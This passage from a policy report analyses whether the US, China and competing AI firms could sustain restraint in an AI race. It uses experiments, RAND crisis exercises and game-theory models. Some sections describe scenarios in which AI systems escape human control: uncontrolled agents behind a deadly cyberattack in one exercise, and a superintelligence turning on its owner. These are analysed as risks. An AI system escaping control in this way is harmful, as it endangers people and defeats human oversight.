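| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk, choosing Unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. If both players follow the same constant plan, always choosing Unsafe is better at the lowest risk and always choosing Safe is better at the highest. But a model that plays a copy of itself faces a rival that tends to make the same choices, which two governments can't count on.

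People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. About an eighth of the races fit none of them. Human players showed all eleven patterns, whereas every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's races followed one of three. A simulation that used one language model to represent a rival government could therefore make the rival look far more predictable than it is.

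The models also responded to different things. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move best predicted the next choice. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on the gap between the players, while the choices of two Google models depended more on the level of risk.

The instructions given to the models could outweigh all of these effects. In a separate test, the researchers described the executive in charge of the company as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-taking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A government that asked a language model for strategic advice might therefore get back the attitude it had written into the request.

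The wording of the game also affects how models play. The researchers presented the same race to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, through several different stories, and its share of Unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33%. Qwen answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. This shows that a model can make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is ahead. Qwen was not one of the seven models, so its errors don't show that they misunderstood the game.

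Pham and colleagues review earlier studies that found similar problems in the prisoner's dilemma, where models' choices changed with the story, the language and the size of the payoffs. The two race experiments kept the chance of another round fixed, so they can't show whether a higher chance would make people or language models more restrained.

### Races with more players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

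| Share of Unsafe choices | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of rivals grew. But adding rivals also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

With no description of the executive's attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. This pattern resembles a fear of falling behind. When the researchers described the executive as very willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than players in last place (50%). This is probably because Unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders included more of the players already inclined to choose Unsafe. The same effect makes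 it hard to tell how falling behind influences people, since their position also depends on their earlier choices. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

### Crisis exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises use people with more relevant experience. Each lasts two hours and usually has ten to sixteen participants, who advise the US president on an imagined AI crisis that changes halfway through. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios.

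*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They also wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether an advantage from AGI would last.

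These exercises support the idea that restraint depends on beliefs about how decisive and lasting an AI lead would be. But participants brought their own views, and those who already favoured confrontation may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage. To separate the effect of these beliefs from that of prior attitudes, researchers could give otherwise similar groups different intelligence briefings about how long a lead would last.

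Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI system had escaped human control, they would need China's rapid help to lock down computer networks and stop the system spreading. They thought it would be very hard to act against China and get its help at the same time.

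A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. A government that had already mobilised against China would then need China's cooperation. Shared fear of a disaster may therefore not restrain rivals if the disaster first looks like an attack. The participants wanted faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks and defences that would be useful no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications.

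About a third of the 50 participants in these four runs were current or former government officials or staff, and the rest were mostly analysts. Their experience makes the exercises a better guide than an online experiment to the arguments advisers would raise. But no participant could lose office or start a war by being wrong, and a two-hour discussion doesn't test whether a government would keep a promise for years.

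Participants in these exercises also advise only the American side, so the results can't show whether a rival would reciprocate restraint. In *Intelligence Rising*, separate teams play governments and companies, so rivals can respond. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system. The game reflects the fear of permanent defeat better than the race experiment does, because a losing team can attack the leader as well as take more risks in its own development.

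Two-sided exercises also reveal misunderstandings that one-sided exercises would not. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with an American and a Chinese team. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

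## What changes when each state contains several competing AI firms?

The United States and China each have several private companies competing to build frontier AI. Restraint between the two governments therefore depends on firms that have rivals at home as well as abroad.

### Reciprocity in a group

As Axelrod and Keohane warned, it is hard to punish one cheat in a large group without hurting everyone else.

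In an invented example with six firms, each firm that holds back gives up 1 point a round and produces 1.5 points of safety, which all six share equally. If all six hold back, each earns 0.5. If one defects, it earns 1.25 and the other five earn 0.25 each. If those five retaliate by no longer holding back, everyone earns nothing, so they would do better to tolerate the defector. But then each firm would prefer to be the one that defects.

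Milder retaliation deters defection much less as the number of firms grows. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015) describes a group version of tit-for-tat called proportional tit-for-tat. If four of a player's five rivals cooperated in the last round, the player cooperates with probability 4/5. With two firms, this is ordinary tit-for-tat, and a firm that defects once gains 0.25 points but loses 0.75 in the next round. With six firms, it gains 0.75 and loses only 0.25 on average in the next round, although some retaliation continues after that.

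The table shows how patient the firms in this example must be for each strategy to sustain cooperation. The last two columns assume that each firm holds back independently with probability 0.9 and the others misread each firm's behaviour in 1% of rounds.

| Firms | Discount factor needed with grim trigger | Discount factor needed with proportional tit-for-tat | Chance that all hold back | Average rounds until the first misreading |
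|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 81% | 50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 53% | 17 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 28% | 9 |

Grim trigger demands less patience, but under it one breach or misreading ends cooperation for the whole group. If twelve firms chose independently, each would have to hold back 99.1% of the time for all of them to hold back together 90% of the time. Real firms are affected by the same investors and the same news, so they may be more likely both to hold back together and to stop holding back together. Getting every firm to hold back matters a great deal in AI, because one unrestrained firm could cause a disaster or persuade the others to race.

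Breaches are also harder to attribute in a group. A jump in a country's chip purchases may show that someone is training a larger model, but not who. Even a known culprit may escape punishment because some players cooperate but leave the punishing to others. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) calls these players second-order free riders. It also cites a 1988 finding by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives.

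In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while selfish ones took over in larger groups. The simulations model strategies spreading through a population, so the exact numbers mean little for AI companies. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that large groups need something besides repeated interaction to cooperate, such as alliances, central institutions, or rewards and punishments between pairs of members. For example, a chip supplier could punish one firm by cutting it off, without hurting the rest.

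### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's disaster, so it may as well try to win.

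The same threshold determines whether giving each firm more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They make it more dangerous in a crowded market, but with few firms they can make it safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few firms.

Gan estimates how much the number of labs might matter. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A slower lab gives safety research more time, but it delays its own profits and is less likely to win the commercial prize. It accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

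Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, this comes to 8.3 percentage points. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of them. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize. A common rule that served all the labs' interests would require only 0.25, because slowing every lab equally leaves their chances of winning unchanged.

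| | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% chance of catastrophe with three labs is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that three labs choose to spend half their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

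The two models differ on what one cautious firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's three-lab example, when one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

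Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't respond if another lab breaks its promise. The model therefore shows why firms need a rule or a credible threat, but it doesn't show that a threat would fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can respond to each other, and mutual pacing can sometimes last. Pacing would probably be harder to sustain among five or six firms.

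### Two games at once

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes a national leader as playing at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at one, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. Joanne Gowa had objected to treating states as individuals, and Putnam's framework includes the people inside them.

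An international deal needs ratification at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any formal or informal process that a country needs to approve or carry out an agreement. If labour unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan, for example, ratification has failed even if no parliament has voted. Ratification would also fail if an AI company kept training a banned model.

The win-set is the range of agreements that a leader could get ratified at home. Suppose two governments are negotiating how fast computing power for AI may grow, as a percentage of its present rate. American interests would accept anything from 60% upwards, and Chinese interests anything from 40% to 80%, so a deal is possible between 60% and 80%. If American firms persuade Congress to reject anything below 75%, any deal must be close to what those firms want. If they raise the minimum to 85%, no deal is possible. Domestic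 opposition can therefore strengthen a negotiator's position or prevent an agreement.

Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses to cheat, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. The shadow of the future deters the first kind but not the second. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a government that cheats may claim it lost control.

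Suppose each country has three leading firms, and each firm independently keeps to a limit with probability 0.9 when its government asks. At least one of a country's firms will then break the limit in 27% of periods, even if the government is sincere. If the government itself orders a breach in another 5% of periods, only about one breach in six will reflect state policy. A rival that treated every breach as state policy would usually punish a government that had tried to keep its word.

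The game between governments and the game among firms also change each other's payoffs. A government that fears losing to its rival may offer its firms contracts and lighter regulation, which makes racing more profitable for them. Faster progress by those firms gives the other government more reason to worry. But restraint by a foreign rival would weaken a firm's best argument against limits at home.

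International pressure can help leaders who want restraint. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus, Japan a higher growth target and the United States an end to its controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted alone. Each government did almost everything it had promised, even though Germany and Japan acted months before the United States and could not have undone their part. The precedent is encouraging, but it is not a close one because Bonn involved allies and ordinary economic policy.

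### Enforcement at home

A government can fine its own firms for defecting, which no authority can do to governments. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a fine of more than 2 points removes the temptation to defect, even for a firm that doesn't care about the future. If the government catches only half of all breaches, the fine must be more than 4. If each government did this, a dozen firms would no longer have to police one another, and the international game would have two players again.

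A fine can't take more than a firm owns, so it may not deter a firm that expects an enormous prize. Inspecting data centres and shutting down a forbidden training run would be more effective, provided the government acted in time. A government that wants to win the international race may also prefer not to restrain its own firms. Even if it did restrain them, its rival would have to check that the rules were actually enforced.

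In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. But the US government has also used competition between firms to weaken their restraint. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement for military use of its models, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes employees of those two companies, who wrote that officials were trying to divide the firms "with fear that the other will give in". They hoped this tactic would fail if each company knew where the others stood.

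China's government has more direct power over its companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share listing two days before trading was due to begin. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit security assessments and register their algorithms before releasing to the public any generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Ant case concerned finance and the AI rules mostly concern content, so neither shows that officials could monitor the pace of research inside a lab. China's leading firms also compete hard with one another. Once others have downloaded an open-weight model, neither the firms nor the government can recall it.

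Beijing's greater control over its companies should make its promises easier to keep, but it also makes an accidental breach harder to excuse, because American officials will tend to assume that a Chinese company acted with permission. Washington can more plausibly say that a firm acted alone, which also gives Beijing a reason to doubt American promises. Both governments could reduce the problem by saying in advance how they would investigate and punish a firm that broke the rules.

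### The proposals of 2026

Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause development. In late July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The statement said that companies and countries both face intense pressure not to slow down alone. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary.

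In September, Amodei published an essay calling for firms to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without assurance that the others will not take advantage. Financial markets add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the executives' statements.

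The companies' next joint step avoided the question of speed. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
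- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The firms also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese company.

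Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast firms may develop AI. Even if its audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the three labs in Gan's model would also spend more on capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The accord might reduce the risk further if the auditors' findings reached the other firms, because faster detection makes reciprocity easier, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers had already adopted common safety measures, with little evidence so far that these work in the long run.

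### Antitrust and the advantage of incumbents

Competition law complicates any agreement between firms to slow down. Such an agreement resembles a cartel, in which rivals restrict what they produce, and the regular meetings and shared information that help firms enforce restraint can also help them fix prices. American antitrust law mainly punishes agreements, so firms that slow down separately because each expects the others to do so face less legal risk than firms that negotiate a limit. However, this tacit restraint is the hardest kind to sustain in a group.

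Gan notes that even the accord's promise of regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Under existing guidance, American authorities judge some joint research and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety standards might pass this test, but a private agreement to delay better products would be harder to defend. Firms that obeyed a limit set by law would largely avoid the problem.

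Restraint might also protect the companies already in front. If every lab slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and the cost of audits falls hardest on small firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of firms improves welfare under some conditions. Anthropic's position shows why rivals might be suspicious. In the same summer that its chief executive signed the employees' statement, the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic gave security reasons and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a crackdown would also make it harder for followers to catch up.

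The suspicion doesn't show that the companies are insincere. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, argues that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A worried company and one that wanted to protect its lead would both ask for such rules, so their support is weak evidence of either motive. Their response to limits that would make them give up their lead would be better evidence. Under the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, for example, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, while the follower continues until it catches up.

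## Which beliefs about payoffs would keep restraint stable?

Even a government that could hold its own firms to a limit would have to decide whether the limit was worth keeping. Several authors have argued that AI is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, and that the United States and China could therefore restrain themselves out of self-interest if each was confident enough that the other would too.

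### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other military and that governments know this. On these assumptions, a race brings three dangers. First, a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres before that happens. Second, a system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it, and progress fast enough to make a lead decisive would leave little time to develop controls. Third, the few people in command of such a system could overthrow their own government.

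Katzke and Futerman conclude that neither state would build superintelligence if it believed the other would not. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same.

The weakest assumption is that racing alone is worth only 2. Officials who trusted their engineers and did not expect an attack would value it much more highly, and at 9 the required confidence would be 50%. The danger of concentrated power may not deter people who expect to hold that power. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States races anyway. It thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It treats both outcomes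 as ruin, so it builds. Restraint gains nothing in this case because it does not affect China's decision.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be for a moratorium to serve each state's interests. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which makes it more likely to win but gives its system a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it does. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs both sides C. Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), reduces the effect of speed on who wins. For two equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pause if

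C ≥ (W/0.3)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1,

and the best reply to a race if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.3)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can be stable from C = | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two cutoffs, the states are in a stag hunt. When one side is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

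An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. The formulas partly support this. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause between equal sides can be stable once the disaster cost reaches 1.6. That threshold rises to 2.8 if one side would win 73% of the time when both made the same choice, because the side behind gains more from cutting corners.

Under the model's "pause", someone still develops superintelligence safely and wins, so the model compares a slow race with a fast one. The states also choose only once, and both know the value of C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing polls, open letters and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can fall as well as rise. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from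 KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, treats whether the conditions now hold as a separate question.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only for a state that expects its rival to hold back too. Their argument therefore depends on their claim in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. This is the argument's weakest assumption, because secret research inside a company is much harder to observe than a data centre.

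Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also compare AI to a stag hunt. For them, the stag is partly the gains from commerce and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as one country escalating because it overestimates the threat from the other. A government that expected a final victory might give up those gains to get it. On the other side, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could add to a state's power, and Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage. These authors mostly disagree about how much a state would gain by winning and how likely a race is to end in disaster.

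### How much confidence is enough?

An example invented for this report shows how these two beliefs determine the game. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a round to each side, final victory 10, and defeat or disaster 0. Each outcome lasts forever, so the states' patience doesn't affect the comparison. A state that breaks out alone wins 55% of the time, because its rival responds late, while a joint race gives each side an even chance. Any race ends in disaster with probability s. The payoffs to the government choosing the row are as follows.

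| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 4.5(1 − s) |
| **Race** | 5.5(1 − s) | 5(1 − s) |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worthwhile if

3q + 4.5(1 − s)(1 − q) ≥ 5.5(1 − s)q + 5(1 − s)(1 − q).

If s is above 0.4, this rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − s)/(10s − 4).

| Chance of disaster (s) | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back alone | Game | Confidence needed |
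|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.85 | 3.50 | 3.15 | Deadlock | Never enough |
| 0.43 | 3.14 | 2.85 | 2.57 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never enough |
| 0.50 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 2.25 | Stag hunt | 50% |
| 0.60 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 | Stag hunt | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | Stag hunt | 5% |

If a race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, which is the condition for risk dominance. If the chance of disaster is 60%, the government needs to be only 20% confident that its rival will hold back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when the chance of disaster is between 40% and about 45%. Below 40%, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint.

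The chances of disaster must be this high to support restraint because victory is worth more than three times as much as restraint and disaster is no worse than defeat. If disaster were worth −10, a 20% chance of it would be enough to support restraint between governments that were at least 40% confident in each other.

The calculations below keep s at 0.5 unless they say otherwise, so the starting point is a required confidence of 50%.

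### A smaller prize and a loser that survives

If victory is worth 8 instead of 10, the required confidence falls from 50% to 20%. A government might value victory less if it expected the loser to catch up eventually, or if it doubted that better AI would let it control a nuclear-armed rival.

The two sides could also agree to share the prize. If the winner gives the loser a fraction f of the 10 points, the required confidence becomes 0.5 − f, so a quarter share halves it to 25%. Tan calculates the share that would make a rival wait as long as a planner who counted the harm to both sides would want:

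(1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

Suppose that in Tan's model a system is 60% likely to be safe, deployment has a cost of 10, and each side would lose 200 in a disaster. The share of the prize needed to remove the whole incentive to hurry is then 47%, or 49% if each side would lose 1,000. An agreement would therefore have to divide the prize almost equally to remove that incentive.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an advance promise to distribute the profits from AI. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break the promise. Sharing technology as AI develops, as in *The IAEA Solution*, is meant to avoid this problem.

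Tan's other remedy is a deposit that developers would forfeit if they deployed a system without safety certification. The ideal deposit would be twice what each side would lose in a disaster, an amount Tan accepts nobody could afford. Both powers would also have to trust whoever held the deposit.

Making defeat less terrible can make racing more attractive. If defeat is worth 2 instead of 0 and victory is still worth 10, racing alone is worth 3.2, more than the 3 from restraint, so no amount of confidence is enough to support restraint. If victory also falls to 8, the required confidence is 30%. The loser's survival therefore supports restraint when it limits what the winner can take. Secure nuclear forces could have this effect, while a promise of generous treatment that barely reduced the winner's gains would mainly make the race less frightening.

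### Catching a breakout early

In the example, the required confidence is proportional to the head start a lone breakout brings. If the chance of disaster is 60% and slow detection raises the breakout's chance of success from 55% to 70%, the required confidence rises from 20% to 80%.

Aarne and Petrie use a similar model to assess whether verification built into AI chips could make an agreement stable. Let v be the value of victory relative to restraint, d the chance that a race ends in disaster, and a the chance that the first side to defect wins. They treat defeat and disaster as worthless. Restraint is stable if

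v(1 − d)a < 1.

When v is 1.5 and d is 10%, restraint is stable only if a defector would have less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep that chance close to 50%. They also think a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement, and that the laggard could offer concessions to persuade it.

These results depend heavily on v. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between governments that want little more than they already have and governments that value every extra resource equally. For the second kind of government, they estimate v at between 2 and 10. At v = 2, the limit on the defector's chance of winning falls from 74% to 56%. They also concede that states would probably prefer conquest by people to destruction by AI, which makes racing more tempting than it is in their model.

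Verification could make the breakdown of an agreement more dangerous. If an agreement only monitors how each side uses its chips, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement failed. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, a state that secretly bypassed the block would gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

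Tan also points out that reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to AGI, but may set off a sprint when it shows that one of them is. The side falling behind might deploy an unsafe system because it knows it is about to lose. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Such agreements are easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and it is not yet widespread. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions because it would need the largest data centres, but this seems optimistic, given how hard it is to tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. They also note that verifying compliance would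 be harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to make breakouts fail. They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to make one country dominant, by covertly interfering with training or physically attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and compare it to nuclear deterrence.

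In the worked example, suppose this threat reduces a lone breakout's chance of success from 55% to 50%, the same as in a joint race. Racing is then worth 2.5 whatever the rival does, so a government would prefer restraint even with no confidence in its rival. But the threat also makes restraint less valuable, because it carries a risk of mistaken attacks and war. If that risk lowered the value of restraint from 3 to below 2.5, both sides would rather race.

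Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat of attack would work. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also prevent it. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with growing paranoia.

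These objections apply most strongly to bombing. A covert cyberattack would be easier to carry out, but it might only delay a project, and the victim might not know whether the cause was sabotage or an accident. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it must attack first, on uncertain evidence.

### Reassurance and resilience

Mazarr's alternative starts with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each side would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, and the ability to retaliate after any attack. These measures would make a rival's lead less useful and a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

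Parts of this plan could work against each other. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them, but a rival could then no longer check what was happening there. Investment meant to prevent a dangerous gap could also look like an attempt to open one.

Mazarr's plan is strongest if AI advances gradually and unevenly, because winning the race is then unlikely to be decisive anyway. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and thinks many of its benefits would take years to reach factories and armies. But he accepts that a single, profound threshold could change both governments' calculations.

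### Dividing one large choice into small steps

Rivals could make restraint safer by agreeing to a series of small limits, with a check after each. Suppose an agreement has ten steps, and a state that breaks one gains only a tenth of the original head start before its rival responds. Its chance of winning is then 50.5% instead of 55%, and the confidence needed at each step falls from 50% to 5%.

Aarne and Petrie describe one way to do this, which they call a ratchet. After a serious incident, for example, new chips might at first block all large computing tasks. The parties would then approve particular kinds of work one at a time. Each approval would be a small decision, and a state that disliked the result could refuse the next one. The system would not cover older chips, and better algorithms might eventually make even small computing tasks dangerous.

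A patient rival could exploit small steps by committing a series of breaches, each too minor to seem worth a crisis. The two sides would need to agree in advance how many breaches would trigger a response. Small steps also fail if a single step brings a decisive advantage. A limit that allowed a modest advance last year might allow a much larger one if AI research sped up.

### Believing that the rival sees the same danger

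Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster at 60% and Beijing puts it at 40%. Washington should hold back if it is at least 20% confident that Beijing will too. But Beijing values racing alone at 3.3 and mutual restraint at 3, so it races, and once Washington realises this, it should race too. Restraint would therefore be unstable if either government thought the risk was too low, even if most of the world's scientists disagreed with it.

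Governments can fail to show restraint even when they agree about the risk. Suppose both put the chance of disaster at 60%, but each thinks there is only a 15% chance that the other is equally worried, and assumes that a less worried rival would race. Both then race, although they would hold back if each knew what the other believed.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Shared warning signs could also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. Statements of concern are weaker evidence, because a government planning to race would also want its rival to be afraid.

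Rival powers can both worry about AI and still disagree about who is causing the danger. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States and China each see the other as the problem. If each thinks it is the more careful developer, both may respond to more alarming evidence by speeding up, as Tan's "saviour premium" implies.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

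Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) also lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to the White House.

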